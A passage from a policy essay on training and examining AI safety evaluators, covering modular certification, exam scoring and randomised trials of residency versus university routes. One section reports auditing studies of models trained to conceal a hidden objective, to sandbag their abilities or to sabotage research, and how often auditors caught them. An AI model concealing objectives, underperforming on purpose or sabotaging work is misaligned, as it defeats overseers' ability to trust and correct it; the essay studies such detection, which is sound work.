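| 30% | Attacks on current models | 1 year |

The percentages are guesses. An examiner could improve them by checking each year how many of last year's questions are still worth asking. The calculation still shows why a single expiry date would work badly. A five-year certificate would last far too long for attack techniques, while a one-year certificate would needlessly retest people on basic statistics such as averages.

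Frequent renewal takes time and money, and professionals may resent it. The American Board of Internal Medicine used to require doctors to pass a long exam every ten years. After strong protests against its renewal requirements, the board apologised in 2015 for parts of the programme. Since 2022, doctors have been able to answer a small number of questions every quarter instead. Evaluators could similarly renew their certification by finding a newly planted flaw every few months. This would take less time than a full exam and reveal sooner when someone's skills had fallen behind.

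Different expiry dates are easier to manage if the certificate comes in parts. Groves and colleagues recommend modular tracks, and one of their interviewees suggested separate tracks for technical testing, risk management and legal questions. Many privacy professionals already begin with a general certificate and add another for a field such as healthcare. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system of tiers and endorsements.

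For a residency, the common part could cover statistics, research methods and ethics, and each placement could lead to its own module. A trainee who spent five months at a hospital would have evidence of competence in testing medical AI without appearing qualified to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. When methods changed, the examiners could rewrite one module without changing the others.

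Modules, like small cases in a logbook, can divide the work into parts that trainees never have to combine, so at least one module should assess a complete evaluation. Employers would also need to understand what completing each module means, which becomes harder as the number of modules grows.

Whichever option they choose, the organisers have to keep the content current. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* quotes a BCS official who recommends the Skills Framework for the Information Age, a list of IT skills that industry helps to update regularly. Several British regulators take a less formal approach. Their joint forum, the DRCF, runs a group where their staff share experience of auditing AI, because the techniques are changing so fast (DRCF, 2026). Supervisors from different hosts could similarly meet every few months to decide which exercises to drop.

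The first AI residency would have to start without an accreditor, but it could make later accreditation easier. It could publish its supervision rules before the first trainees arrive, invite an experienced evaluator from another organisation or a medical residency inspector to visit during the year, and publish the visitor's report, including the criticisms. The programme should also keep records of what each trainee did and who observed it, since a future accreditor or professional register might use these records to recognise early graduates.

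## How to measure which route trains better evaluators

To find out whether residents become better evaluators than people who spend the same year at a university, someone has to test both groups on the same work. An accreditor could confirm that a residency supervises its trainees closely, but a funder would still not know which group was better. The figures that programmes already collect are poor substitutes for such a test.

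### Why the usual measures mislead

Papers and hires partly reflect whom a programme admits, as with the fellowships. They also depend on opportunity, which differs between the routes. University students have more time and freedom to publish, while residents meet potential employers every day. A residency could therefore do worse on papers and better on hires even if both routes trained people equally well.

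Trainees' confidence is no better as a measure of skill. *An assessment of the simulated performance of basic clinical procedures* tested junior doctors on nine procedures when they graduated and again after seven months of work. Their ratings of their own proficiency were almost unrelated to the share of steps they performed correctly, with correlations of 0.08 in the first test and -0.11 in the second. Observers' overall ratings correlated fairly well with that share at first (0.65) but much less well later (0.22).

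Supervisors see more of a trainee's work than any examiner does, but they have reasons to be generous. *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* (McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues, 2004) compared supervisors' and second markers' marks for reports by 399 medical students in Edinburgh. Supervisors marked their own students almost half a step higher on a scale from A+ to E. Most supervisors were also second markers, so the same people seem to have been stricter with students they did not know.

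Some supervisors also pass trainees who should fail because they feel unable to state their true judgement, as Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*. *Variability and dimensionality of students' and supervisors' mini-CEX scores* reports that supervisors' scores for medical students bunched near the top of the scale, and notes that supervisors who must choose between coaching and judging usually choose coaching. Such leniency would bias a comparison of routes in favour of the residency, because a supervisor who has worked beside a trainee for months will probably mark more generously than a lecturer with a hundred students.

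### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In a planted-flaw test, the examiners know the right answer, so the result depends much less on anyone's goodwill. The best-known example in AI is an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training, at the expense of what people wanted. They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, taught Claude about them, and then trained it to conceal its objective.

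According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found it. The fourth could only query the model, and failed despite extensive efforts. One of the researchers told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits.

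The result is better evidence about access than about skill, since the fourth team might have succeeded with access to the model's weights. An exam that compares two training routes would have to give every candidate the same access and time. It would also take a lot of work to prepare, because Anthropic needed several months to build the model, and nobody can retake the same test after learning the answer.

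Researchers have since run several similar exercises. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked one Anthropic researcher to work out which of five models would sabotage the company. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people the full records of AI safety experiments. Twelve of the records contained deliberate flaws, and the other 10 were honest work.

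| Exercise | Who searched | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Four teams | A few days | Three teams found it |
| Hidden abilities | One team of three or four | 160 person-hours, then 80 more | One of five models classified correctly, then two of five |
| Overt sabotage | One researcher with an AI agent | 2 hours | All five models classified correctly |
| Flawed research | 25 people with AI tools, working separately | 90 minutes per record | 17% of flaws fully identified |

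The researcher who needed two hours was not necessarily more skilled than the team that spent 240. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, whereas the team faced models that its opponents had trained to fool it. Five models are also too few to grade anyone, since someone guessing by coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of labelling all five correctly.

The sabotage exercise suggests that one skill worth testing is spotting evidence of sabotage in individual transcripts. Working alone, the AI agent drew attention to only one of the three saboteurs, because its averages and summaries obscured clear evidence in the transcripts. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

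*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, built to compare tools for AI investigators. The investigators succeeded 51 percent of the time on models trained in the way that made the behaviour easiest to find, and 22 percent on those trained in the way that made it hardest. A candidate's score would therefore mean little unless the examiners knew how difficult the flaws in the exam were to find. They could estimate this by running AI investigators on each version of the exam, although people and AI systems tend to miss different things.

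These models would work better as practice material than as exam questions, because anyone can download them and read descriptions of their behaviours. The same is true of the model in Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which copies the hidden-objective experiment. Examiners could instead use the published methods to plant new behaviours and keep them secret. But Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that planted behaviours may be unlike those that arise by accident.

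### What an exam should score

The most obvious score is the share of planted flaws that a candidate finds. The pass mark should depend on how working evaluators do, because even people with relevant experience can miss most flaws. The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues could rerun code and use AI assistants, yet on average would have found fewer than 4 flaws in 20. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which 607 peer reviewers read papers to which a journal had added nine major errors, and found an average of 2.6.

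False alarms should count against candidates too, or a candidate could do well by calling everything suspicious. The auditors flagged 30 of 55 flawed cases but also 17 of 49 honest ones. If only 1 percent of real research were sabotaged, fewer than 2 percent of flags raised at these rates would be correct.

One way to score both kinds of error is to ask candidates how likely each case is to contain a flaw and calculate a Brier score:

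Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a flawed case and 0 for an honest one, and lower scores are better. The auditors averaged 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Taylor and colleagues used a stricter rule. Their team won only if it gave every guilty model at least a 90 percent probability of guilt, gave every innocent model no more than 50 percent, and supported each accusation with evidence that a referee found legible.

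Real evaluations have no answer key, so an exam could also measure whether a candidate agrees with a second evaluator who has the same evidence. The score should allow for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each flag 10 percent of transcripts at random, they will agree on 82 percent of them. Agreement of 91 percent therefore gives a kappa of only 0.5. Evaluators can also agree because they make the same mistake. All five auditors of one research record at least partly identified the same major flaw, but all five missed two others. An AI system alone would be a doubtful second evaluator, because the choice of system can change the result. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), auditors based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed widely about how often the same DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests.

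The last measure is the quality of a written conclusion. Each candidate would receive the same test results and company documents and write a short conclusion about safety. Experienced evaluators who did not know the candidate's name or training route would then mark whether the conclusion claimed more than the evidence supported.

Blind markers can disagree badly. In Edinburgh, the marks of supervisors and second markers had a correlation of 0.28. Second markers and the further markers who settled disputes had a correlation of only 0.11, though that figure is low partly because the disputed reports were the ones that markers found hard to agree on. Averaging several marks helps. If any two markers' scores have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average of k marks is:

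reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.28, the examiners would need six markers to reach a reliability of 0.7. If training and a detailed rubric raised r to 0.5, three markers would give a reliability of 0.75.

An exam can compare training routes only if training can improve the score, and it may not. Shenoy and colleagues told auditors the right answer after each case, but the auditors did not clearly improve on later cases. Among 15 auditors who described their background, experience in machine learning or AI safety had no clear relationship with the share of major flaws they found. The numbers are small, and many people completed only a few audits. Still, examiners should try their exam on experienced evaluators and beginners before using it in a trial. If both groups score the same, either the exam does not measure what experience teaches or experience teaches less than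 its supporters think.

### How long an exam has to be

Suppose that an exam contains 20 planted flaws and the pass mark is 15. A candidate who finds a share p of such flaws in the long run, with each success independent of the others, passes with a probability of:

P(pass) = sum, for k from 15 to 20, of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws from 20. The table compares this exam with a shorter one and a longer one, all with a pass mark of 75 percent.

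| Planted flaws | Pass mark | Chance of passing for someone who finds 60% | Someone who finds 70% | Someone who finds 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 23% | 49% | 91% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 93% |
| 40 | 30 | 4% | 31% | 97% |

An exam with twenty flaws separates most weak candidates from most strong ones, although about one weak candidate in eight still passes. It is unreliable for candidates near the pass mark. Someone who finds 70 percent of flaws on average should fail but has a 42 percent chance of passing, and doubling the exam's length only reduces that to 31 percent.

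Grouping flaws in the same research record may also reduce how much information an exam provides. If examiners plant the 20 flaws in five records, four to each, a candidate who misunderstands one record may miss all four of its flaws. With a correlation of 0.2 between results on flaws in the same record, the exam provides about as much information as 12 or 13 independent flaws.

A test with 20 flaws could take each candidate nearly three working days. The records that Shenoy and colleagues used had between two and three flaws each on average, so the test would need seven or eight of them, plus a similar number of honest records. At 90 minutes per record, that comes to about 22 hours. Examiners could save time by giving everyone 20 flaws and asking only those who score close to 15 to take a second set.

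### A randomised trial

A trial could use the same exam to compare the routes. Applicants would already have a technical degree and would agree to accept either route. A lottery would then send half to a one-year residency and half to a university programme of the same length and cost. If the residency cost $150,000 per person, the university could spend as much on stipends, small classes and computing power. Without equal budgets, the trial might only show that more expensive training works better.

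The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding a difference by chance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Suppose candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and the funder cares about a difference of 10 points, or two more flaws found in every 20. Then n is 2 × 7.84 × 3.24, or about 51 people per group and 102 in total. The standard deviation is a guess, so a pilot should measure it first.

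A programme that recruited 30 people a year and split them evenly between the two routes would need four intakes. One intake would put only 15 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 18 points or more. Few funders would expect a difference that large, so finding no significant difference after one intake would be only weak evidence that the routes work equally well.

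An entry test could reduce the number of people needed. If entry scores had a correlation of 0.6 with final scores, adjusting for them would remove 36 percent of the variance in final scores, and about 33 people per group would be enough, though recruiting them would still take three intakes. Alternatively, several programmes could agree on one exam and recruit all 102 people in the same year. In a longer trial, the examiners would have to write new flaws for each intake and compare the groups within each year, so that an easier exam in one year did not favour one route.

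Medical researchers have already tried something similar on a small scale. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a multicentre pilot randomised trial that used five manuscripts, each with ten deliberate errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found 22 randomised trials on peer review, a few of which tested training for reviewers. If medical journals can run such trials, a funder about to spend millions on evaluators probably could too.

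### What would spoil the trial

Dropouts would shrink the sample and could bias the result. One of the reviewer trials randomised 51 people but analysed only 35. At that rate of loss, the AI trial would need 75 people per group. If struggling residents quit while struggling students stayed, the residency would look better than it was. The organisers should pay everyone, including those who left early, to take the final exam, and count them in the group the lottery assigned them to.

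Differences in teaching quality could affect the results as much as the choice of route, since trainees in other professions tend to do better under better supervisors. If the residency recruited the field's best evaluators and the university did not, the trial would mainly compare the teachers. Each route should therefore run at several sites. With only one university, nobody could tell whether a poor result came from academic training or from that university's course.

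The exam could also resemble one group's training, as the interviews did for the New Hampshire law students. The model residency would use planted flaws all year, so an independent examiner should write the final test, and both groups should practise the format beforehand. The organisers should also test people again two or three years later, with flaws hidden in their ordinary work, because the evidence from Boston's teachers suggests that an early result can reverse.

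AI tools may be the hardest problem, because an exam could measure the tool rather than the trainee. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people test a shopping assistant with and without AI help. The help raised their average rate of successful attacks from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, but participants often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change.

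Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors two reports by Claude Opus 4.8 in most cases. With half credit for partial answers, auditors who had these reports scored 22 percent on the planted flaws, while a single report scored about 24 percent on its own. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, scored 37 percent without human help. The study had only ten experiments, so the gap between that score and the human score is uncertain, but a candidate who secretly submitted such a model's report might well beat most honest candidates.

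Banning AI from the whole exam would make the exam unlike the job. Examiners could hold a short supervised part without AI, to test whether candidates can reason about evidence themselves, and a longer part in which everyone uses the same tool. They should also give the longer part to the tool alone. If the tool scored 40 percent and the candidates averaged 41, examiners would learn almost nothing from that part about the candidates' training. They could make it more informative by including mistakes the tool is known to make and asking candidates to find them.

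### Weaker designs that are easier to run

Some good applicants will refuse to be assigned to a university or a residency by lottery. A residency with more qualified applicants than places could instead allocate its places by lottery, then test both the winners and the losers a year later. The losers would find jobs, join fellowships or begin degrees, so the results would show whether the residency beats whatever else these people would have done. This would not isolate the comparison with a university, but it may be more useful to a foundation deciding whether to fund a residency at all.

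The draw should include only applicants the programme would be happy to admit. Paying people to sit the exam would matter even more than in the full trial, because applicants who lose the draw have no obligation to the programme, and the busiest or most successful of them might not turn up for an unpaid exam.

A programme could admit everyone and still have a comparison group by staggering the starts. It might accept 30 people, choose 15 at random to begin in January and the rest in July, and test all of them at the end of June. The difference in scores between the groups would show the effect of the first six months of training compared with waiting. No untrained group would remain after July, so the programme could not measure whether the benefit lasted. With 15 people in each group, it would also miss any effect much smaller than 18 points unless it repeated the comparison and combined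 the results.
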